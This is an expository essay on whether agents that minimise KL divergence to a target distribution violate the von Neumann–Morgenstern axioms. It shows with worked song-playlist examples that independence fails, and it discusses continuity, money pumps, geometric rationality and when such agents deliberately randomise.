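# Do agents with distributional goals violate expected-utility coherence?

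## What is a distributional goal, and what does coherence demand?

A distributional goal is a target probability distribution over outcomes. An agent with such a goal tries to give each outcome its specified probability, or to get as close as its options allow. In standard decision theory, by contrast, each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by probability. Many economists and philosophers hold that rationality requires maximising expected utility. They defend this view with coherence arguments, claiming that an agent whose preferences do not fit the theory can end up acting against its own goals. An agent with a distributional goal seems to have preferences of this kind.

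### Outcomes, lotteries and divergence

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson defines it the same way in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory. So two situations that differ in any respect the agent cares about are different outcomes, even if they look alike to everyone else.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A medical treatment, for example, is a lottery over recovery and its alternatives. A sure outcome is the lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. An agent can also mix lotteries. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between two lotteries, the result is a third lottery, in which each outcome's probability is the average of its probabilities in the first two.

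Suppose a program picks the next song for a listener, and only two outcomes matter: A, a familiar song, and B, a new one. The program has the target distribution p = (0.7, 0.3), so it aims at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. Its policy, the rule by which it acts, yields the achieved distribution q = (0.5, 0.5). The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

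KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

For each outcome x, one takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of achieved to target probability, weights it by the achieved probability, and adds up the results. In the example:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the arguments. In the same example, KL(p‖q) is 0.082, and with other numbers the two directions can differ widely. Agent designers mostly use KL(q‖p), the "reverse" KL, which is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the target.

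### Where distributional goals come from

One source is control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) studied an agent that directly sets the probabilities of the system's next state. At every step the agent incurs a penalty for the state it is in and a second penalty equal to the KL divergence between the probabilities it chooses and the "passive dynamics", the probabilities that would hold if it did nothing. Todorov had introduced this second penalty in the earlier *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* for computational reasons. With it, the equation for the lowest achievable future penalty, which is normally hard to solve, becomes linear.

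Todorov's simplest example is a coin. Heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The coin is fair if the agent leaves it alone, which gives an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails reduces the state cost to zero but adds a KL cost of ln 2, about 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The best policy is to bias the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Todorov remarks that optimal actions in his framework are generally random.

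That set-up has no explicit target, but *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) derives one by rearranging the cost. The state cost and the KL penalty are both averages under the achieved distribution, so they can be combined inside a single logarithm. Their sum then becomes one divergence from a new reference, which is the passive probabilities multiplied by e to the power of minus the state cost. For the coin, this reference gives heads 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184 and tails 0.5. Scaled to sum to 1, these are 0.27 and 0.73, the same probabilities that Todorov's agent chooses. An agent that weighs costs against effort can therefore also be described as one that tries to match a target.

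The second source is active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as forms of statistical inference. Its agents have no reward signal. As Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, put it in their review, the framework represents preferences as probability distributions where classical decision theory uses scalar utilities. The agent minimises a quantity with the name "expected free energy", and one way of splitting that quantity gives two terms:

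expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence from the agent's predicted observations to its preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average noise in the observations, given the hidden state of the world. An active-inference agent is therefore a pure KL minimiser only when ambiguity is zero or the same for every option, such as when it sees the state of the world directly. Results about KL minimisation carry over to the full framework under that condition, but otherwise need checking.

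*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) shows how current work specifies such goals. The paper gives the agent a "preference distribution" over states and computes risk as the divergence from predicted to preferred states. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one state, and a soft goal spreads it over several. The designer can also set intermediate goals by supplying a different distribution for each time step. The paper tests hard and soft goals, with and without intermediate goals, on a three-by-three grid where the goal is in the corner opposite the start. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes of five steps. Agents with hard goals and intermediate goals did best, and all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on.

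Torresan and colleagues scored the agents in that experiment by how often they arrived in the corner, not by whether an agent with a soft goal spread its visits in proportion to its preference distribution. The soft distribution was a means of guiding an agent to a place, and using it that way doesn't conflict with expected utility. The coherence question arises when the distribution itself is the agent's goal. The more recent *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) keeps the same formal pattern and presents a preference distribution over future states as the replacement for a reward function.

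*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) brought the two lines together in a conceptual framework, without experiments. The framework has an "actual distribution" over everything in the system, including inputs, actions and internal representations, and a "target distribution" over the same things that expresses the agent's preferences. Perception and action both serve to reduce the reverse KL divergence between the two. Ordinary rewards are a special case in which the target probability of each course of events is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If two courses of events differ in reward by ln 2, the target makes the better one twice as probable as the other. In expected-utility theory, the same difference would simply make it better, and the agent would have no reason ever to choose the worse one.

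### Evidence objectives and divergence objectives

There are accordingly two things an agent might do with a target distribution, and Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, gave them separate names. With p for the target and q for the achieved distribution, they are:

- Evidence objective: maximise Σ q(x) ln p(x)
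- Divergence objective: minimise Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The evidence objective is expected-utility maximisation with the utility function u(x) = ln p(x). An outcome that the target makes probable has a utility near zero, an improbable one has a large negative utility, and the agent goes for the best average. The divergence objective contains the same average and one thing more:

KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) − H(q)

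Here H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) is the entropy of the achieved distribution, which measures how spread out it is. It is zero for a sure outcome and ln 2, or about 0.693, for a fair coin. Minimising the divergence maximises the sum of the evidence objective and the entropy. The song example shows how much difference the entropy term makes.

| Achieved distribution q (A, B) | Evidence objective (higher is better) | Entropy | KL divergence (lower is better) |
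|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| (0, 1) | −1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

The evidence maximiser plays a familiar song every time, because A is the most likely outcome under the target and any chance of B lowers the average. The divergence minimiser ranks the exact match first, the fair coin toss second and always playing a familiar song third. Millidge and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with a two-peaked target. The achieved distribution narrowed to a spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective.

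The two objectives are easy to confuse because they use the same p and the same logarithm. Sweeney and colleagues define utility as ln p and observe that the expected score is highest when the target and achieved distributions coincide. That is true for a weather forecaster, who looks for the p that scores best against a fixed q. An agent instead has a fixed p and chooses q, and the second row of the table has a lower expected score than the first.

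The two objectives rank options identically when every available option leads to a sure outcome and the agent cannot randomise, because all the entropies are then zero. Hafner and colleagues make the corresponding point for environments where the entropy of the inputs is constant. The objectives also nearly agree when the target is very peaked. With p = (0.99, 0.01), an agent that always goes for A comes within 0.01 nats of a perfect match, so a hard goal like the one in the grid experiment barely distinguishes a divergence minimiser from a utility maximiser.

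Millidge and colleagues were mainly interested in exploration. When hidden causes produce the agent's observations, the entropy term includes the information the agent expects to gain about those causes, so a divergence minimiser has a reason to explore that an evidence maximiser lacks. They also suggest that divergence objectives explain "probability matching", which psychologists have often recorded. When one option pays 90% of the time and another pays 10% of the time, people tend to pick the second about a tenth of the time, though they would earn more by never picking it. The explanation works if the target assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to choosing the two options. If the target concerns being paid, the agent produces that mixture only when it wants to be paid with probability 0.82, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. So the divergence objective can accommodate probability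 matching, but doesn't predict it until the target is specified.

### The four axioms

What the divergence minimiser might be violating is a short list of conditions on preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set them out in the 1940s, in the theory that still anchors the subject. The conditions concern how an agent ranks lotteries, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, restate them for use in machine learning. In words:

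- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one between.
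- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Independence is the least obvious of these axioms and matters most for distributional goals. Suppose the agent prefers M to N, then learns that a coin will be tossed first. On heads it gets its choice of M or N, and on tails it gets K regardless. The axiom requires it to still prefer M. The argument for this is that the choice only makes a difference on heads, where the agent gets the option it prefers.

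Some presentations, such as Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, add a fifth condition called Reduction, which requires an agent to value a gamble with several stages exactly as it values the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Others build this into the definition of a lottery. A KL objective automatically satisfies Reduction when the agent applies it to the whole problem, since the formula depends only on the overall distribution q.

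Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, Σ q(x)u(x). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The agent need not calculate anything or have a number in mind. The theorem leaves open whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms.

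The theorem is about whole rankings, so we learn little from checking whether utility maximisation could have produced a single piece of behaviour, because it nearly always could have. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to make any policy maximise utility, by rewarding the agent with +1 whenever it acts as the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does not. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues concede that a KL objective can trivially describe any system that has settled into a stable distribution, by taking that distribution as the target. A real disagreement between the two kinds of goal has to appear in how an agent would choose across many different sets of options, with its goal and its list of outcomes held constant.

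### Money pumps

Philosophers use money-pump arguments to get from the theorem to a demand on rational agents. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as an argument that an agent who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance.

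The standard example involves circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It seems that this person will pay a little for each swap and keep trading forever. Schwarz points out a flaw in this version, which assumes that the person treats each offer as if it were the last. Someone who foresees the whole series will refuse one of the swaps and keep their money. This is why Gustafsson's definition includes the clause about knowing the problem in advance.

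He repairs the argument by putting the payment first. The person holds an apple and knows that up to three offers will follow. First, they can pay a penny to keep the apple and end the offers. If they decline, they can swap the apple for a pear, which also ends the offers. If they decline again, they can swap it for a quince. The person reasons backwards. At the third offer they would take the quince, since they prefer it to the apple. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and they would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between a pear and an apple less one penny. If having the apple rather than the pear is worth more than a penny to them, they pay, although they could have kept the apple for nothing by declining all three offers.

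The argument works with a sure loss of anything the agent cares about, not only money. It also assumes that, in working out what they would do at the third offer, the person considers only what is still on the table and ignores the offers already declined. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability: a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. He accepts it and uses it to construct money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence that he considers compelling, and something close to one for continuity. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs no substantive assumptions, whereas every money-pump argument does, and those assumptions may be false.

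The fruit pump cannot exploit an agent with a KL objective. Such an agent ranks lotteries by a single number, their divergence from the target, so its preferences cannot be cyclic. If the agent can be exploited at all, it must be because it violates an axiom other than transitivity.

Arguments about advanced AI agents often assume that they will maximise expected utility, on the grounds that any other agent would be exploitable and a capable agent would not stay exploitable for long. A designer who gives a system a target distribution therefore wants to know whether it will keep that goal and behave as the goal implies, or turn into a utility maximiser. Does an agent with a distributional goal randomise where it could have acted with certainty? Can anyone exploit it? And if so, is it under pressure to change?

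## Which axioms of expected utility does a KL objective break?

A KL objective breaks independence. It satisfies completeness and transitivity for any target, and it satisfies continuity unless the target gives some outcome zero probability. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence restores continuity but not independence. The table applies to targets that give at least two outcomes positive probability.

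| Axiom | Reverse KL, no zeros in the target | Reverse KL, a zero in the target | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Transitivity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Continuity | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Independence | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Completeness and transitivity hold because the agent ranks lotteries by a single number, even if that number can be minus infinity. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), a reinforcement-learning paper on agents that score whole distributions of reward, uses the same fact to shorten a proof. Every such score satisfies completeness and transitivity, so one that is not an expected utility must violate independence or continuity.

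### The entropy term

The source of the trouble is the entropy term that separates the divergence objective from the evidence objective. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the agent's score for a lottery q is:

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln p(x) + H(q)

The first term is linear in the probabilities. Each ln p(x) is a fixed number, so moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another always changes the term by the same amount. In the song example, with target (0.7, 0.3), moving a point from the new song to the familiar one adds 0.0085, whatever the agent's current probabilities are.

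Entropy, by contrast, falls faster as the probability of the familiar song approaches 1. Raising that probability from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the entropy by only 0.0002, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers it by 0.042. Entropy is strictly concave: a mixture of two different lotteries has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Adding a linear term preserves strict concavity, so the mixture's whole score is also higher than the average of the two lotteries' scores. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states the matching theorem for the divergence, which is convex: the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the divergences.

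### From a non-linear formula to a violation

A non-linear formula does not prove that an agent violates independence. Suppose a program scores each lottery by the square of the probability of a familiar song. It ranks lotteries exactly as it would by the probability itself, which is an expected utility with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. Any increasing function of expected utility ranks lotteries the same way expected utility does. Independence has to be tested by looking at which lotteries the agent finds equally good, because relabelling the scores cannot change that.

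Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, draws this test as a triangle in which every lottery over three outcomes is a point and the corners are the sure outcomes. For an expected-utility maximiser, the lines connecting equally good lotteries are straight and parallel, and Machina notes that independence is equivalent to linearity in the probabilities. A KL agent's lines are curved. If the target gives each outcome a probability of one third, the best lottery is the centre of the triangle, which scores 0. The midpoints of the sides each score −0.405, and the corners each score −1.099. Near the centre, the lines form closed loops around it.

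Strict concavity guarantees this curvature for every target. If two different lotteries have the same finite score, any mixture of them scores higher than both, so the straight path between them leaves the set of equally good lotteries. An expected-utility maximiser that was indifferent between the two would also be indifferent among all their mixtures. Applying an increasing function to the KL score leaves the set unchanged, so no utility function on outcomes reproduces the ranking.

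The violation is easy to produce with two songs, A and B. The agent prefers getting A for sure (score −0.357) to getting B for sure (score −1.204). We then mix each option with the same third lottery, which also gives A for sure, and give that lottery a weight of 0.7.

- With A: 0.7 A and 0.3 A, which is simply A for sure. Score −0.357.
- With B: 0.7 A and 0.3 B, which matches the target. Score 0.

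Independence requires the agent to prefer the mixture with A, since it prefers A to B. The agent prefers the mixture with B.

In the coin-toss version of the axiom, the program first tosses a biased coin. On tails, with probability 0.7, it plays a familiar song. On heads it can play either. Tails affects this agent's choice on heads, although the defender of independence argues that it is irrelevant to a choice that only matters on heads. The familiar songs played on tails already bring the overall probability of A up to its target, and the agent wants the remaining 0.3 to go to B. The reversal also occurs when the probability of tails doesn't exactly match the target. The agent picks B on heads whenever that probability exceeds about 0.29, as it does with a fair coin, and picks A below that.

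Machina reports a similar dependence in human choices, where what people want if a coin lands heads may well depend on what they would have gotten if it had landed tails. An agent with this dependence cares about a property of the whole lottery that the individual branches lack, and is not confused about probabilities.

### Betweenness

Economists who gave up independence in the 1980s often replaced it with a weaker axiom. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, built a theory on betweenness. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, betweenness requires any mixture of them to rank strictly between the two. If the agent finds them equally good, any mixture must be equally good too. Geometrically, the lines of equally good lotteries must be straight but need not be parallel. Dekel considers the axiom appealing as a standard of rationality, and it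 permits well-known human choices that expected utility rules out.

The KL agent fails both parts. It prefers A to B, but it prefers a mixture of 0.7 A and 0.3 B to either. With a target of (0.5, 0.5), the two sure outcomes are equally good, each scoring −0.693, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0. A KL objective is therefore further from expected utility than the theories that Dekel and others proposed as replacements.

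A KL objective violates betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. The KL agent never ranks a mixture below both lotteries, but it can rank one above both. Dekel notes, citing work by Green, that an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that it later carries out the plan it judged best at the start, if and only if it never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. The KL agent can therefore fail to carry out its original plan.

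*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) uses a related axiom, monotonicity, in a theory of how to choose between algorithms. Under this axiom, if one lottery is better than another, a mixture of the two is better when it gives more weight to the better lottery. The paper paraphrases this as a preference for "more of a good thing." A KL agent violates monotonicity because it prefers a higher probability of the familiar song only until that probability reaches 0.7.

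### When independence survives

Independence doesn't fail in every mixture. Suppose an agent mixes lotteries M and K, with weight w on M, and that no outcome is possible under both. The entropy of the mixture is then the average of the two entropies plus the entropy of the coin that decides between them. In terms of scores:

score of mixture = w × score(M) + (1 − w) × score(K) + H(w)

where H(w) = −w ln w − (1 − w) ln(1 − w). If the agent compares this with a mixture of N and K, and N and K also have no outcome in common, the same H(w) appears on both sides and cancels. The agent prefers the mixture with M exactly when it prefers M to N, as independence requires.

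Suppose the music program can also play a jingle, C. If it prefers the familiar song to the new one, it still does when a coin toss might replace either song with the jingle. The reversal in the two-song example happened because the third lottery was A, one of the two options being compared. Mixing it with B added an entropy bonus of 0.611, while mixing it with itself added none.

*Procedural Mixture Spaces* (Rommeswinkel, 2019) derives a score of this form from axioms. The theorem keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence but drops an assumption that most presentations leave unstated, namely that mixing a lottery with itself gives the same lottery. An agent with the resulting preferences either maximises expected utility plus a weight times the entropy of the mixing, or also distorts the probabilities and uses a different entropy formula. Rommeswinkel interprets the entropy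 term as the pleasure or displeasure of going through a random process, such as the thrill of watching a roulette wheel.

Applied to the songs, this theory counts a coin toss between A and A as a real gamble. That toss scores −0.357 + 0.611 = 0.254, which is higher than the score of 0 for the toss between A and B, so independence holds. But such an agent values the toss itself, which an agent with a target over songs does not. If an agent cares only about the probabilities of the songs, a toss between A and A is the same as A, and the agent violates independence. Rommeswinkel also mentions the option of keeping the usual treatment of mixtures and requiring independence only when the third lottery has no outcomes in common with the other two. A KL agent satisfies this restricted axiom.

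Adding entropy to expected utility is an old idea in the study of gambling. *On the Utility of Gambling* extends a 1976 proposal by Meginniss, and *Utility of gambling II* (2008) derives a weighted utility term plus an entropy term for gambles with known probabilities. These models accommodate the Allais paradox, the best-known evidence that people violate independence.

The paradox involves two choices. In the first, a person chooses between a sure 100 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. People commonly take the sure 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. No expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer both, because the difference in expected utility between the two options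 is the same in each choice.

Rommeswinkel explains the pattern with a negative weight on entropy. The sure 100 million has no entropy and the alternative gamble has 0.380, while the two options in the second choice have nearly equal entropies, 0.347 and 0.325. Someone who dislikes entropy enough will accept lower expected utility to avoid it in the first choice, where the options' entropies differ a lot, and follow expected utility in the second.

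A KL agent can't show this pattern, because it puts a positive weight on entropy. It takes the sure 100 million only if the riskier option's expected utility is at least 0.380 lower than the safer option's, and it takes the 10% chance of 500 million only if the riskier option's expected utility is at least 0.021 higher. The difference in expected utility is the same in both choices, so the agent can't meet both conditions. If the difference lies between these limits, the agent makes the opposite choices, taking the gamble first and the 11% chance second. The Allais evidence weakens the claim that people obey independence, but it doesn't support the particular way a KL agent violates it.

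### Outcomes with zero target probability

A KL agent satisfies continuity if its target gives every outcome a positive probability. As *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* (2026) notes, the divergence is then always finite, with the convention that an outcome of zero achieved probability contributes nothing. If one lottery ranks between two others, the score changes continuously as the agent shifts weight from the better of the two to the worse, so some mixture of them has the same score as the lottery in between.

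Continuity fails when a designer gives an outcome zero probability in the target. Suppose the target is (0.7, 0.3, 0), where C is now a song with offensive lyrics. A for sure scores −0.357, B for sure scores −1.204, and C for sure scores minus infinity. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be as good as B, but every mixture with any chance of C, even one in a billion, scores minus infinity, the same as C for sure.

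The problem is familiar in statistics. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023) discusses using the KL divergence to grade predictions of human behaviour. In one example, 100 people choose among three actions, and one person takes an action that two rival predictions gave zero probability. One prediction is closer to the data on both other actions, but both receive an infinite loss, so the divergence cannot distinguish them.

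If every available action carries some tiny risk of C, the agent finds all of them equally bad and has no reason to choose the safest. This also violates independence, for a reason unrelated to entropy. The agent prefers A to B, but becomes indifferent between them when a small chance of C is mixed into each. An evidence maximiser with the same target has the same problems, since its utility for C is ln 0. The infinite penalty causes these problems, and if the target contains no zeros, an evidence maximiser no longer conflicts with any of the axioms.

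Replacing the zero with a small number restores continuity, but it can leave only a small penalty for risking C. Suppose the target probability of C is one in a million, and the other two songs keep their proportions. Playing C for sure now carries a penalty of 13.8 nats. A 1% risk of C, with the other songs in their target proportions, carries a penalty of 0.082 nats, even though the risk is ten thousand times the target. That is slightly less than the 0.087-nat penalty for playing familiar and new songs equally often. A designer who wants C to be very rare needs to check what penalty the chosen number implies for the risks the agent is likely to face.

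### Forward KL and geometric rationality

Swapping the arguments gives an agent that minimises the forward KL, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − Σ p(x) ln q(x). The target p fixes the first term, so the agent maximises Σ p(x) ln q(x), the average log of the achieved probabilities q, weighted by the target.

This objective is a special case of "geometric rationality", an alternative to expected utility theory that the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defines in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (VNM is von Neumann–Morgenstern). A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions instead of one, with weights that sum to 1. To score a lottery, the agent calculates the lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the weighted geometric mean by raising each expected utility to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.

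Forward KL ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of expected utilities. Each outcome x has its own utility function, equal to 1 if x happens and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the target probability p(x). The expected utility of a lottery q under that function is q(x), the probability of x. The geometric mean is therefore ∏ q(x)^p(x), and its logarithm, Σ p(x) ln q(x), gives the same ranking as forward KL.

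For the two songs with target (0.7, 0.3), the exact match has a geometric mean of 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3 = 0.543, and the fair coin toss has 0.5. A for sure and B for sure both have zero, because each leaves out an outcome that the target includes. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and B, so independence requires it to be indifferent between a 0.7 chance of A plus a 0.3 chance of A, which is A for sure, and a 0.7 chance of A plus a 0.3 chance of B. But it strongly prefers the second mixture, because that matches the target exactly.

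If the target puts all its probability on A, the score reduces to ln q(A), which increases with the probability of A. So in this one case the forward-KL agent maximises expected utility, despite the logarithm.

Continuity always holds for forward KL, because the geometric mean falls smoothly to zero as the agent withdraws probability from an outcome. Forward KL also penalizes outcomes with zero target probability much less than reverse KL does. With target (0.7, 0.3, 0), a 1% risk of C gives a forward divergence of only 0.01 nats, provided the other songs keep their proportions, while the reverse divergence is infinite. However, the forward divergence is infinite for any lottery that entirely omits A or B. A designer would therefore need reverse KL to forbid an outcome, and forward KL to guarantee that every outcome with positive target probability has a chance.

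Garrabrant defends the loss of independence with an example about fairness. Alice and Bob, a married couple, must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. Since Bob will probably get his way, they decide to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

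Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.8 for Atlanta and 0.4 for both Boston and California, and Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California. With equal weights, the geometric mean of their utilities is 0.447 for Boston and 0.4 for Atlanta. Adding the 80% chance of California reverses the order: the score is 0.635 if the other 20% goes to Atlanta and 0.6 if it goes to Boston.

The example gives a reason to care about the whole lottery when a choice affects two people with competing claims. It is less clear that this reason applies to a target distribution, because outcomes, unlike people, have no claim to a share of probability. It applies best when the target expresses a compromise, for example between listeners with different tastes. Garrabrant also argues that the couple can avoid exploitation by keeping to their original plan, but whether their preferences are reasonable is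 a separate question.

### Expected utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows, conversely, that expected-utility maximisation is itself close to matching a distribution. The post treats optimisation as a form of compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that are probable under a model p and long ones to improbable outcomes, with an ideal length of −log p(x) for outcome x. An agent can then aim to bring about a world that has a short description in a code built for p.

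With a target of 0.7 for familiar songs and 0.3 for new ones, a familiar song has a description length of 0.515 bits and a new one 1.737 bits. Always playing a familiar song gives an average length of 0.515 bits, while matching the target gives 0.881 bits, so an agent that minimises average description length always plays a familiar song.

Average description length, or cross-entropy, is the evidence objective with the sign reversed, and so equals KL(q‖p) + H(q).

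Wentworth shows that any utility function on a finite set of outcomes fits this form. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant, taking exponentials, and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives a distribution p whose cross-entropy ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. An expected-utility maximiser therefore minimises the sum of the divergence from p and the entropy of the outcomes. A KL agent minimises only the divergence, and it breaks independence because nothing cancels the entropy term inside the divergence.

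If an agent cannot affect the entropy, it can only minimise the divergence, so the two objectives coincide. Wentworth adds that this can always be arranged by including more in the description of an outcome. Suppose a fair coin is tossed whatever the agent does, and an outcome records both the song and the result of the toss. The target distribution gives song A probability 0.7 and song B probability 0.3, with the coin fair and independent of the song. The agent can ignore the coin and play A, or play A on heads and B on tails. The entropy of the full outcome is ln 2 under either policy. The divergence is 0.357 for the first policy and 0.780 for the second, which are the evidence scores of the same song distributions with the sign reversed. The KL agent therefore always plays A, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

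So an agent whose outcomes are songs prefers the coin toss to always playing A, while an agent whose outcomes are songs together with the coin's result prefers always playing A, even though both use the same formula and the same target for the songs. Whether a KL agent violates independence therefore depends on the list of outcomes, and changing the list can remove the violation by changing what the agent wants.

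Wentworth's construction also doesn't fix the constant that multiplies the utilities. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices whatever its value. With utilities of 1 and 0, a constant of 1 gives the target (0.731, 0.269), and a constant of 10 gives (0.99995, 0.00005). Minimising cross-entropy leads to the better outcome with certainty in both cases, but minimising KL leads to two very different policies, so the constant is part of a KL agent's goal.

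### How much expected utility the agent gives up

That constant controls how far a KL agent departs from expected-utility maximisation. Write it as 1/β, so that the target probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(u(x)/β). A small β gives a sharply peaked target. Substituting this target into the KL score, multiplying by β and dropping a constant shows that the agent maximises:

Σ q(x) u(x) + β H(q)

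Let q be the lottery the agent chooses and m the available lottery with the highest expected utility. The agent chose q although m was available, so the expected utility of q plus β H(q) is at least the expected utility of m plus β H(m). Entropy is never negative, so the shortfall in expected utility is at most β H(q). And as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows, entropy is highest for the uniform distribution, where it equals ln n if there are n outcomes. Therefore:

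shortfall in expected utility ≤ β ln n

The bound holds for any set of available lotteries, even when the agent cannot reach its target. Millidge and colleagues observed that the evidence and divergence objectives become identical in the limit of a highly peaked target, and the bound makes this observation precise.

If two outcomes' utilities differ by 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069. If the agent can match its target, it gives the worse outcome a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045, so its expected loss is also about 0.000045, far below the bound. The agent still violates independence, because it prefers a chance of the worse outcome below about 0.00012 to no chance at all, while an expected-utility maximiser would always prefer none. But someone watching this agent would need tens of thousands of choices to detect the violation. With β = 1, the worse outcome has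 a target probability of 0.269, and a few dozen choices would usually be enough.

The shortfall depends on the number of outcomes as well as on β. Suppose there are a million outcomes, one with utility 1 and the rest with utility 0, and β is still 0.1. The target makes the best outcome about 22,000 times as probable as any other single outcome, but there are so many others that its probability is only 0.022. An agent that matches this target perfectly misses the best outcome about 98% of the time. The bound is 0.1 × ln 1,000,000 = 1.38, which exceeds the whole range of utilities, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the guaranteed shortfall below 0.01 with a million outcomes would require a β below about 0.0007.

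## When does such an agent deliberately randomise?

A KL agent randomises when a mixture of its actions brings the distribution of outcomes closer to its target than any single action would. This depends on the available actions as much as on the target, so the same agent can randomise in one situation and choose a single action in another.

An expected-utility maximiser never gains from tossing a coin. If it takes action M with probability w and action N otherwise, its expected utility is:

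w × EU(M) + (1 − w) × EU(N)

This is an average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. If M is better, any weight on N lowers the average. If the two are equally good, every mixture is as good as either, so the agent may toss a coin but has no reason to. In their survey of experiments, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) therefore treat a strict preference for randomising as a violation of expected utility. They add that it also violates betweenness, the weaker axiom that a KL agent violates too.

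The proof assumes that the coin only decides which action the agent takes. A poker player has a different reason to bluff at random. Opponents who spot a pattern will respond to it, so the same bluff wins less often.

### The condition for mixing

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that produces the lottery q1, and considers shifting a little probability to another action, which produces q0. The divergence from the target then changes at the rate:

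Σ q0(x) ln( q1(x) / p(x) ) − Σ q1(x) ln( q1(x) / p(x) )

The logarithm is positive for outcomes that q1 produces too often and negative for those it produces too rarely. If the first average is lower than the second, q0 on balance gives more weight than q1 to the outcomes q1 produces too rarely, so mixing in a little of q0 reduces the divergence. Otherwise a small amount of q0 doesn't help, and because the divergence is convex, neither does a larger one.

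The same condition has a more memorable form. The action q1 is best on its own if and only if, for every other available q0:

KL(q0‖p) ≥ KL(q0‖q1) + KL(q1‖p)

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved this for any convex set of distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. If an agent can toss coins, the distributions it can choose from form such a set. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, also writes the condition as a comparison of two averages, which makes it easy to check. The averages are linear in q0, so if no individual action improves on q1, no mixture of actions does.

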